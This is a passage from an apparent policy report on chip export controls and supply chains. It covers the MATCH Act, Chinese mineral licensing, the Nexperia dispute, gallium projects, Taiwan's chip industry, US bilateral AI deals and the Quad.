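The servicing clause applies to machines already in those factories. It covers installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice, and the original text would require the government to refuse licences for all of them. This could hurt Chinese production sooner than a sales ban would, because a factory that cannot buy new machines can still use its old ones for as long as it can maintain them.

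Allies would then have 150 days to adopt controls with "the same practical effect". If an ally failed to do so, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the tools exported from that country. It could do so by extending US jurisdiction to the machines, as the foreign direct product rule does, or by restricting the American components inside them. ASML is exposed to the second method because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for DUV machines. The department could lift these controls once the ally had matched them, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

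For the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 22 April meeting, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Provision | Original text | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Policy on sales licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
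| Servicing at restricted factories | Licence required and refused | Licence required |
| Immersion DUV machines | All, by description | By reference to the US control list |
| Restricted companies' partners | Many covered | No general clause |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The substitute no longer describes immersion DUV machines, but it still seems to cover most of them, because it refers to an entry on the US control list and removes one of that entry's technical limits. The clause that requires licences for servicing doesn't say that officials must refuse them, but officials would have to certify every year that they reviewed servicing applications under "the same standard", which apparently means the presumption of denial that applies to sales.

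The bill does not name the allies it would bind. The Netherlands and Japan clearly qualify as countries that make the covered tools. Germany could too, since the substitute covers components and directs officials to consider optics, which Zeiss supplies to ASML.

If the substitute became law on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or until 27 October with the extension. Chinese companies would have the same eight to ten months to buy whatever allied law still allowed. If they again spent an extra $1 billion a month, they could stockpile another $8 billion to $10 billion of equipment. The bill requires US officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling only if they extend the deadline.

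### The Dutch answer and the defence bill

The Dutch foreign ministry publicly rejected the bill in November 2026. According to Stanciuc, it argued that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had warned in October that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, and Chinese companies have had a strong reason to replace foreign tools since 2022. Still, a complete ban would give Chinese toolmakers more customers.

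By then the bill's supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass by year's end. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of measures on advanced chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support made some chip legislation more likely to pass, but did not settle what it would require of allies.

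IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be postponed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support for further restrictions on chip technology. As of 8 December, Congress had not decided, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was about to visit Washington to argue against the bill. The bill's deadline is also unsettled. Its Senate sponsors described a 150-day deadline when they introduced it, while the House substitute allows 240 days.

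### Persuasion or threat

Most existing allied controls came about through persuasion. The Netherlands restricted EUV machines in 2019 without an American law setting a deadline, and the Netherlands and Japan have both added to their control lists several times since 2023. These decisions were never purely voluntary, because the US government could always have used its own rules against Dutch and Japanese companies. But both governments could defend the controls at home as their own security policy, which is harder when they are obeying a foreign law.

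Persuasion was also slow. After the understanding of late January 2023, Japan took about 177 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took about 217. Both countries would have missed the MATCH Act's original 150-day deadline, and they would have met the later 240-day deadline only because they had already agreed in principle when the count began.

A deadline would probably speed up additions to allied control lists. It would do less for controls on buyers and end uses, because the Netherlands and Japan lack the legal powers the bill requires. The Dutch government could list more machines and refuse to license them for the restricted factories. It could not block everything else those factories buy unless it listed nearly every part they use or gained new powers. The EU could name the factories in sanctions, but that requires unanimity. The United States might therefore impose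 its controls on Dutch companies even if the Dutch government had done everything its law allowed.

The bill's sponsors can reply that four years of negotiation have left these gaps open while China has bought billions of dollars' worth of equipment. They can also point out that American toolmakers lose sales to allied competitors under the present rules. To address that concern, the substitute forbids any waiver that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. That wording and Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China will encourage Dutch critics who suspect a commercial motive.

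Allies also risk Chinese retaliation for controls that the United States wanted. When the Netherlands moved closer to the American position, China's ambassador there warned that "China won't just swallow this".

The exemption of December 2024 is a better model than the MATCH Act for countries that have already begun to cooperate. It let the Dutch and Japanese governments decide on their own exports, but they could lose the exemption if they fell behind. Washington could make the exemption depend first on matching lists and servicing rules, which allies can largely manage under existing law, and allow more time for new powers over buyers and end uses. South Korea is a harder case because by the end of 2024 it probably had the legal power to act and had been offered an exemption, but three months later it had used neither.

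## Securing minerals and chips, and Taiwan's place

China can retaliate against chip controls, so a coalition that withholds technology also has to keep its own factories supplied. It needs suppliers outside China, or stockpiles that last until those suppliers are ready. China's leverage comes largely from refining minerals and packaging chips, work that other countries gave up because it earned them little. Packaging means cutting finished wafers into chips and giving each one a protective case and electrical contacts.

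### China's licensing rules

In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The rules were still in force in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and officials decide each application separately. Licensing gives Beijing finer control than a ban would. Officials can approve one country's orders quickly and delay another's, and they learn from the applications whose production depends on Chinese material.

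In October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They added five rare earths and some processing equipment, and covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. A foreign product needed a licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. Officials would review case by case any sales for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

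China suspended the October rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China then extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until 27 January, although sales to American military users remain illegal. Such short extensions discourage investment in refineries elsewhere, because a refinery takes years to repay its cost and its backers cannot tell whether Chinese metal will be scarce or plentiful by February.

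### The Nexperia case

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips for airbags, lights and other car parts. More than 70 per cent of them go through China for assembly, testing or packaging, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026).

The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which included Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The Dutch government then used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's main decisions, and an Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The government denied acting under American pressure, but Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that removing Zhang might earn it an exemption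 from the American rule.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. By late October Volkswagen and Volvo were warning of factory closures, and Honda had cut production in Canada, according to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers cannot use a part until they have certified its reliability.

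The truce between Trump and Xi ended the emergency. Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, China began to allow chip exports on 1 November, and the Dutch government gave up its powers over Nexperia on 19 November. But Wingtech did not get the company back. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended, AP reported.

Nexperia has since split in practice. Its court-appointed managers say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech for $2 billion over what it calls a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Chinese court has frozen about $300 million of Nexperia's assets (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026).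 On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the business or face fines of up to €300 million, but Wingtech says the ruling has no force in China.

China's pressure worked quickly, since the United States suspended its rule and the Netherlands suspended its order within two months. It also gave Nexperia a reason to leave China, and the company is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. An American rule set off the crisis, but European and Japanese carmakers suffered much of the harm, and this is the most awkward fact for a coalition.

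### Gallium from ore to chip

Even a trace metal such as gallium can be a chokepoint. A tonne of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of it. Refineries dissolve the ore in caustic soda to make alumina, and a plant attached to the refinery can extract gallium from the leftover liquid. Other companies purify the metal, combine it with arsenic or nitrogen, and make wafers for radar, lasers and power electronics. A gallium shortage would not stop production of AI processors, which are made of silicon, but data centres use gallium in some of the lasers that link servers and in some power supplies.

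China produced about 900 tonnes of low-purity gallium in 2025, or 99 per cent of the world total, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026). Russia made six tonnes and Japan three. The United States used 19 tonnes and has produced none from ore since 1987. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan had the ore and know-how to make gallium, but stopped between 2013 and 2016 because China sold it more cheaply.

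Gallium is no longer cheap outside China. Low-purity gallium cost $420 a kilogram in China in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). In April 2026 buyers elsewhere were paying $1,850 to $2,000, an increase of 175 per cent in a year, according to Argus' *Metallium advances US gallium recovery project* (2026). SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe* (2026) reports that high-purity metal reached about $2,350 in Europe in May. These prices rose while China had suspended its ban on sales to the United States, probably because exporters still needed licences under a 2023 rule.

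The largest new source of gallium will be a plant at Alcoa's Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia. It should make 100 tonnes a year, which requires the gallium from at least two million tonnes of bauxite. In August 2025 the partners hoped to decide on the investment by the end of the year and start production in 2026, according to Medianet (2025). They decided to invest in July 2026, according to Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026), and broke ground in August. The project is fast because the refinery and its ore supply already exist.

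The Greek company Metlen plans to start production in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year in 2028. With the 15 tonnes planned in Kazakhstan, the three plants would supply 165 tonnes a year, more than eight times what the United States uses. But China could produce another 700 tonnes a year from plants it already has, enough to drive all three out of business.

### Which tools work, and when

Stockpiles help immediately. American companies held 3.4 tonnes of gallium at the end of 2025, enough for about 65 days. A full year's supply would cost $38 million at $2,000 a kilogram, far less than the cost of a stopped production line. In February 2026 the US government announced Project Vault, a reserve of many minerals for civilian manufacturers, with a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank. But stocks run out, and governments that buy during a shortage push prices up for one another. Governments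 also have to store minerals in the right form, since raw gallium is little use to a country that can't purify it.

A price floor protects a new producer against cheap Chinese metal. The government guarantees a minimum price and pays the difference when the market falls below it. In July 2025 the Pentagon promised the American company MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for two rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium, for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays $50 a kilogram. Rare-earth prices have collapsed before, after soaring when China cut exports in 2010, and the American producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. If gallium fell from $2,000 to $420 a kilogram, the Wagerup plant's annual sales would drop from $200 million to $42 million. A floor of $600 would then cost governments $18 million a year, so the guarantee is affordable, at least for gallium.

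Offtake contracts, in which customers agree in advance to buy a plant's output, do the same job with private money. Metlen has sold about a quarter of its planned gallium to an American technology company, but European customers have been reluctant to commit, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). A Japanese chemical company will take up to another 16 per cent, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece’s METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*. The reluctance makes sense for each European company, because a long contract may leave it paying more than its competitors if Chinese supplies stay open, and a plant financed by other buyers may still sell to it in a crisis. An alliance loses nothing when Greek gallium goes to Japan if its members have agreed to share supplies in an emergency.

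Joint investment can settle in advance how partners will divide the output. Business Wire's *Governments Announce Support for Alcoa's Gallium Critical Mineral Development Project* (2025) describes a plan for Wagerup under which the American and Australian governments and Alcoa would receive gallium in proportion to their stakes. The US stake is about $174 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*, and Japan is also a partner. Co-ownership takes longer to negotiate than a subsidy, and this project was delayed by more than six months.

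Shared warning of shortages is the cheapest tool. Tan proposes a network, modelled on Five Eyes intelligence sharing, that would predict Chinese retaliation and prepare a response before any member changed its export rules. The G7 already has a platform for coordinating against economic coercion. Notice alone was not enough in the Nexperia case. Dutch officials knew the American rule was coming, but Washington used the notice to demand that Zhang leave, and nobody told carmakers to stock up on chips.

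### Partnerships and what they have built

The Minerals Security Partnership, which the United States launched in June 2022 with nine other countries and the European Commission, had no fund of its own. It introduced mining and refining projects to lenders in member states. In February 2026, at a meeting of more than 50 governments, the United States replaced it with the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE), with South Korea as its first chair. The concentrated minerals market was described at the meeting as "a tool of political coercion", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

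Vice President JD Vance proposed that members form a trading zone with common price floors enforced by tariffs. This would protect every new refinery in the zone, and importers of cheap metal, rather than taxpayers, would pay for it. But manufacturers inside the zone would pay more for minerals than their Chinese competitors, which would most affect members that export cars and machinery, such as Germany and Japan.

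The United States has also made bilateral deals. In October 2025 it agreed with Australia that each would put at least $1 billion into projects within six months, and a week later it signed a similar framework with Japan. These deals overlap with the Pax Silica Fund and with a minerals initiative in the Quad. By July 2026, Export Finance Australia counted two projects that had reached a final investment decision with government support since the Australian deal: the gallium plant and Arafura's rare-earth project.

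| Project | Backing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, heavy rare earths | Japanese state agency and trading company, since 2011 | Producing since 2025 |
| Sangdong tungsten mine, South Korea | Almonty, a private company | Trial production since September |
| Metlen gallium, Greece | €90 million European Investment Bank loan towards a wider project | Under construction, due in 2027 |
| Wagerup gallium, Australia | Australia, Japan, United States, Alcoa | Ground broken in August |
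| Arafura rare earths, Australia | Australian government support | Investment decision in May |

Only the oldest of the five projects is in full production, and it shows how long the work takes. According to "The World and Japan" Database (2026), Japan financed Lynas in 2011 to produce light rare earths, and production of the heavy ones, which China nearly monopolizes, began 14 years later. The tungsten mine's weakness is a shortage of smelting capacity. Mines outside China are producing more ore, but smelters cannot keep up, according to SMM's *One Market, Two Prices*, so a coalition that pays for mines but not refineries will have to send its ore to China.

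### How much the world depends on Taiwan

No stockpile could replace Taiwan for long, because advanced chips go out of date within a few years and each customer needs its own design. The Australian Institute of International Affairs cites the usual figure that TSMC makes 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips. This is close to an estimate that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the capacity for chips below 10 nanometres in 2019. In 2024 the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan's share was 69 per cent in 2022, with the rest in South Korea. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47 per cent by 2032, when the United States would have 28 per cent.

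The lower figures understate how much AI developers depend on Taiwan. Samsung's advanced factories have had trouble winning customers, so Taiwan's share of output is probably higher than its share of capacity. TSMC also makes nearly all leading AI processors.

TSMC is now building abroad. The table gives its plans as they stood in early 2026. Smaller numbers mean newer processes.

| Plant | Process | Production |
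|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Second half of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | By 2030 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first | 12 to 28 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second | 3 nm | Later in the decade |
| Dresden, Germany | 12 to 28 nm | End of 2027 |

The German plant and the first Japanese one will supply carmakers and other industrial customers, using processes too old for leading AI chips. Arizona can make AI processors, but it has had to send them to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Until packaging plants open in the United States, losing Taiwan would also stop most of Arizona's output of AI chips.

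Taiwan's government wants to keep the most advanced chipmaking at home. Officials used to say that plants abroad must stay one generation behind, but in late 2025 they began to speak of two generations, the "N-2" rule. TSMC started volume production at 2 nanometres in Taiwan at the end of 2025. Its 3-nanometre plant in Arizona will meet the stricter rule in 2027 only if officials count A16, the successor to the 2-nanometre process, as a separate generation. The rule probably limits TSMC less than it seems, because the company prefers to develop each process near its research centre in Taiwan anyway.

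### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese believe that these factories help protect the island from invasion. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. In one version, the factories deter China directly, because Chinese industry needs Taiwanese chips and a war would stop production. In the other, the United States and its allies would have to defend Taiwan, because their economies could not do without its chips.

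The coalition's export controls have weakened the argument that China's dependence on Taiwanese chips deters it from attacking. China can no longer legally buy most of TSMC's best AI chips, so it has less to lose if the factories stop, although it still imports huge numbers of simpler Taiwanese chips. The prospect of economic losses also doesn't always prevent war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its trade with Europe, and the Communist Party's claim to Taiwan is far older than the chip industry.

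China would gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories, because they need foreign spare parts, chemicals, software and engineers every week. But a government that wants Taiwan for political reasons might accept losing the factories.

The second version assumes that dependence makes allies more willing to defend Taiwan, but it could equally make them cautious. A US president who expects a war to destroy the factories might press Taiwan to make concessions, especially during a blockade that left the factories intact. American interest in Taiwan also began long before TSMC was founded in 1987. In 1958, the US Navy helped supply Taiwanese-held islands under Chinese shelling. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to providing defensive arms but does not oblige it to fight. China also did not invade before TSMC became important, so the absence of an invasion since then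 is weak evidence for the shield.

### The US–Taiwan deal

On 15 January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed to cut the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent, the rate for Japan and South Korea. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, Taiwan Clinch Deal to Cut Tariffs, Boost Chip Investment* (2026), Taiwanese chip companies would increase financing for their American operations by $500 billion. That total combines investment with credit guarantees, which are promises to cover loans if borrowers default. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* lists at least $250 billion of company investment and $250 billion of guarantees from Taiwan. The investment includes $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged in 2025, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

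The chip terms reward Taiwanese companies for moving production to the United States. According to Baker McKenzie, a company building a plant there can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the special tariffs on chips. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its output. For a plant designed to make 100,000 wafers a year, the company could import 250,000 tariff-free wafers from Taiwan during construction and 150,000 afterwards. The plant's own 100,000 wafers make up the difference, so the company can sell as many as before, but Taiwan's share of the supply falls to 60 per cent.

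The chip terms may outlast the others. In February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law used to impose the general tariffs did not authorise them, but the chip tariffs rest on a different law. Taiwan's legislature also had to review the fuller trade agreement that followed that month, according to World Trade Scanner's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

The United States is not among the dozen or so states that recognise Taiwan, so the signatories in January were the two sides' de facto embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (IT-Online, 2026). USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* refers to "both territories" and "the Taiwan side", avoiding calling Taiwan a country. Taiwan can also work with coalitions without signing an agreement. Pax Silica lets it take part as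 a non-signatory, and it can copy its partners' export controls in its own law, as it did in 2025 when it listed SMIC and Huawei.

These methods work well for trade and technical rules, but they give Taiwan no vote, so it cannot stop members from setting terms for its most important company. A larger coalition makes this harder to fix, because any member that fears Beijing's reaction can object to full membership for Taiwan.

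### Does moving the factories weaken Taiwan?

Lutnick said in January that he wanted 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who had led the negotiations, called that impossible. Their disagreement is partly about security, because factories in Arizona would keep American customers supplied whatever happened to Taiwan, and the published terms of the deal include no promise of military help for Taiwan in return.

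The effect on the shield will be slow. Under the 2024 forecast, Taiwan would still have nearly half the world's advanced chipmaking capacity in 2032. Losing it would still be a disaster for the American economy, and would also cut TSMC's plants abroad off from the engineers and research in Taiwan that improve each process. If the second version of the shield is right, American willingness to fight might decline somewhat in the 2030s, but the opening of another plant in Arizona would not end it.

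Production abroad can even help Taiwan in a blockade. If the coalition would run out of AI chips within months, its members would have strong reason to seek a quick settlement on China's terms. With factories elsewhere, they could hold out longer, and China would gain less by waiting. That benefit depends on packaging as much as on wafers, so the next packaging plant in Arizona or Japan may help both Taiwan and the coalition more than another wafer factory would. Taiwan still carries most of the risk if the American commitment weakens, so its government could reasonably ask for faster arms deliveries or a firmer place in joint planning before it lets its newest chipmaking processes go abroad.

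## Making technology deals: US bilateral partnerships and the Quad

The US–Taiwan deal of January 2026 is one of many bilateral technology agreements the United States has made since early 2025. Pax Silica has more members, but the bilateral deals contain most of the specific promises of chips, investment and joint research.

### Why governments deal in pairs

Two governments can agree quickly. The United States signed technology memorandums with Britain, Japan and South Korea within six weeks in the autumn of 2025, whereas CoCom's members took ten years to agree on which computers to control. Part of the reason is that the memorandums are far looser than CoCom's lists. Two governments can also fit the terms to what each has. The UAE's agreement is mainly about data centres, while Britain's also covers nuclear power and quantum computing.

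Bilateral talks favour the larger side. British negotiators may not know what Washington has privately offered Japan, and Britain and Japan cannot easily refuse a US demand together. The United States can also make technology cooperation depend on concessions on unrelated issues, such as food standards or taxes.

Bilateral deals with the United States do not commit its partners to one another. If the United States makes deals with nine countries, those nine would need another 36 deals to give each other the same terms. Without a deal with Japan, Britain has no claim on Japanese chip materials in a shortage, however good its relations with Washington are.

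Countries also accumulate deals, each of which needs officials to run it. Japan, for example, has a technology memorandum and a minerals framework with the United States, and belongs to both Pax Silica and the Quad. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported in July that the United States had signed more than 28 minerals agreements, and that officials were worried about staff shortages at the Commerce and State departments.

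A change of leader can end a deal or force the partners to start again. In 2022 President Biden and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced an initiative on critical and emerging technology. Trump and Modi replaced it in February 2025 with one called TRUST, which has much the same agenda.

### The partnerships compared

None of the agreements in the table is a treaty. The last column gives the latest dated development.

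| Partner | Legal form | AI content | Money pledged | Delivery | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Non-binding memorandum, September 2025 | Research, standards, data centres | £31 billion by US companies in Britain | Companies have abandoned some pledges | Suspended December 2025; still in talks, October 2026 |
| Japan | Non-binding memorandum, October 2025 | Exports, standards, research | $550 billion in the US, under a separate trade deal | First $36 billion of projects, mostly energy | Projects named February 2026 |
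| South Korea | Non-binding memorandum, October 2025 | Exports, standards, research | $350 billion in the US, under a separate trade deal | Slowed by the need for a Korean law | US tariff threat over the delay, January 2026 |
| India | Leaders' joint statement, February 2025 | Plan for AI infrastructure | $500 billion of purchases from the US, under separate trade terms | Plan due by the end of 2025 | Tariff dispute eased, February 2026 |
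| UAE | Government framework, May 2025 | Five-gigawatt campus, chip exports | $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years | Up to 35,000 top chips approved for G42 | Approval given November 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Memorandum, November 2025 | Chip exports, data centres | Almost $1 trillion in the US | Up to 35,000 top chips approved for Humain | Approval given November 2025 |
| Qatar | Government deal, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion | Too early | Announced 23 November 2026 |

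The sums are a poor guide to how much AI cooperation will follow. Only the British figure consists mainly of AI infrastructure. South Korea's includes $150 billion for shipbuilding, and the largest of Japan's first projects is a gas power plant in Ohio. American companies were to invest in Britain, while the Asian and Gulf partners promised to invest in the United States or buy from it.

The Gulf agreements are easier to check because the chips need US export licences. Under the 2025 plan, the UAE would reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, about a third of the company's reported annual share. It approved the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

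Qatar's national AI company, QAI, gets a larger share of its country's allowance. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), QAI may receive up to 100,000 chips, and American companies may install up to 200,000 more in Qatari data centres. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's new name for AI.) If each chip is at least as powerful as an H100, QAI's allowance is at least twice what the AI Diffusion Framework would have let a second-tier country import by the end of 2027. In return, Qatar must accept rules on who can enter the data centres, who can use the chips remotely, and how operators check their customers.

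Both sides of the Gulf deals deliver in instalments, so Washington can refuse the next licence if chips go missing, and a Gulf government can slow its investments if licences do not arrive. This should make the deals firmer than their legal form suggests, but it also lets either side reopen the terms at any time.

### What happened to the British deal

Britain was the first country to sign a Technology Prosperity Deal, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* describes the aim as cooperation on science and technology that brings "tangible benefits" to both countries' citizens. For AI, the plans included joint research, shared standards and more exports of models and data centres. A working group was to start within six months and oversee the work, according to the law firm Crowell's *A Special Relationship Reboot*. *American-British Trade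 and Technology Partnership* (Biskup and Markiewicz, December 2025) says the deal and its companion trade agreement defined Britain as America's closest partner in innovation.

That same month the United States suspended the deal. British officials said Washington had pushed for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume, TRT World reported. Other cooperation continued. Ministers had just celebrated an agreement on medicines, and Britain asked only to restart the technology work as soon as possible, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

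Talks resumed in February 2026 but stalled over Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and its Online Safety Act, which regulates online platforms. In August, after Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff, Britain said it was willing to discuss the tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). But it reportedly meant to keep the tax until an international replacement was ready. In September, PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that British diplomats had told Trump officials, days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, that he would not target American technology companies.

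By late October the two sides had not settled either dispute, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Companies had also abandoned some of the £31 billion of investment they had announced alongside the deal. OpenAI pulled out in April. The suspension may not have caused these withdrawals, because companies had their own reasons to reconsider, including public opposition to data centres.

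The episode shows that such a deal gives the smaller partner almost no protection. Washington suspended it within three months over matters that had nothing to do with AI, and Britain had no remedy. But the United States gained little from the suspension. Ten months later Britain still had both the tax and the online safety law, probably because it could do without most of what it had lost. Threatening to withhold chips would put more pressure on a partner than threatening to withhold joint research.

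Britain has since looked for other arrangements. In June 2026 its business secretary, Peter Kyle, proposed a similar partnership with the European Union, according to Martuscelli's *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (2026). If both partnerships went ahead, Britain would have to work on AI with two partners that disagree about how to regulate it. Military cooperation with the United States has been easier. The two governments already work with Australia in AUKUS, and in September they were setting up a new AI defence partnership, according to the Russian newswire ПРАЙМ's *Британия и США создают новое оборонное партнерство в сфере ИИ* (2026).

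### The American AI Exports Program

Alongside its deals with governments, the United States has begun to offer standard packages of American AI to any approved buyer. Trump ordered the programme in July 2025 to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "full-stack" package must have five layers:

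1. hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers and cloud services
2. systems that prepare and label data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

A consortium of companies must be able to supply all five, although a customer may buy only some. An American company has to lead it, and the American subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot be members or subcontractors, and a package cannot include an open model that any of these companies developed.

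Companies from allied countries can join the programme, but mostly in supporting roles. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally come from manufacturing in the United States. This is hard to achieve because Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, though the Commerce Department can accept a lower share. In exceptional cases a foreign company may be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI model, but only in a package for its own country. A French developer could supply the model for a package sold to France, but not for one sold to Kenya. Allies that want to export their own AI will therefore face competition from the programme in other markets.

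The department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it expected. On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia, including one led by Salesforce, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Its timetable had suggested decisions by about mid-September. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies. The sellers get faster reviews of their export licences and priority when they seek federal loans, but the programme guarantees neither a licence nor a loan.

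No country appears to have bought a package by the end of November, two weeks after the first selection. This is unsurprising, since applicants had to name their target markets but not a buyer. The first sales may come from a second phase, which opened on 30 November and lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The rules partly meet this objection by favouring markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and a rival from a country of concern, but they also let the department select a package for any foreign market. Total sales are therefore a poor measure of whether the programme works. A more useful measure would be the number of buyers who had a serious Chinese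 offer and chose the American one because of something Washington added, such as a loan or a quicker licence.

### What the Quad has delivered

The Quad, made up of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, has no treaty or secretariat. Its leaders set up a technology working group at their first summit, in March 2021. That September they published principles for designing and using technology in line with democratic values and human rights. In 2023 the Quad added principles supporting technical standards that industry develops by consensus.

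The Quad's practical work has been modest. It promoted Open RAN, which lets mobile operators mix network equipment from several makers instead of buying everything from one company such as Huawei. By 2024 the members had committed about $20 million to an Open RAN network in Palau, a Pacific country of some 18,000 people. They also mapped weak points in the semiconductor supply chain, agreed to share information about shortages, and offered $7.5 million for joint research on AI in farming. These projects may help their users, but none changes who controls advanced chips.

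In July 2025 the Quad foreign ministers launched a Critical Minerals Initiative to diversify supplies and recover metals from electronic waste. The larger sums have gone through bilateral agreements, such as the US–Australian deal that supports the Wagerup gallium plant.

India was due to host the Quad leaders' summit in 2025. That August, the United States raised its tariff on most Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. The summit never took place, probably mainly because of the tariff dispute. A quarrel between any two of the Quad's four members can stop all four leaders from meeting. US-Indian relations improved in February 2026, when the United States cut the tariff and India joined Pax Silica.

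The Quad leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026, their first meeting in two years, according to Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) lists an expanded undersea cable partnership, closer work on cybersecurity and a business forum in early 2027. For AI, the leaders backed an "Accelerator" to coordinate and fund access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific, but gave no budget. *Quad's big critical minerals push* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that Trump also announced plans for critical minerals, though the joint release has no separate item on minerals.

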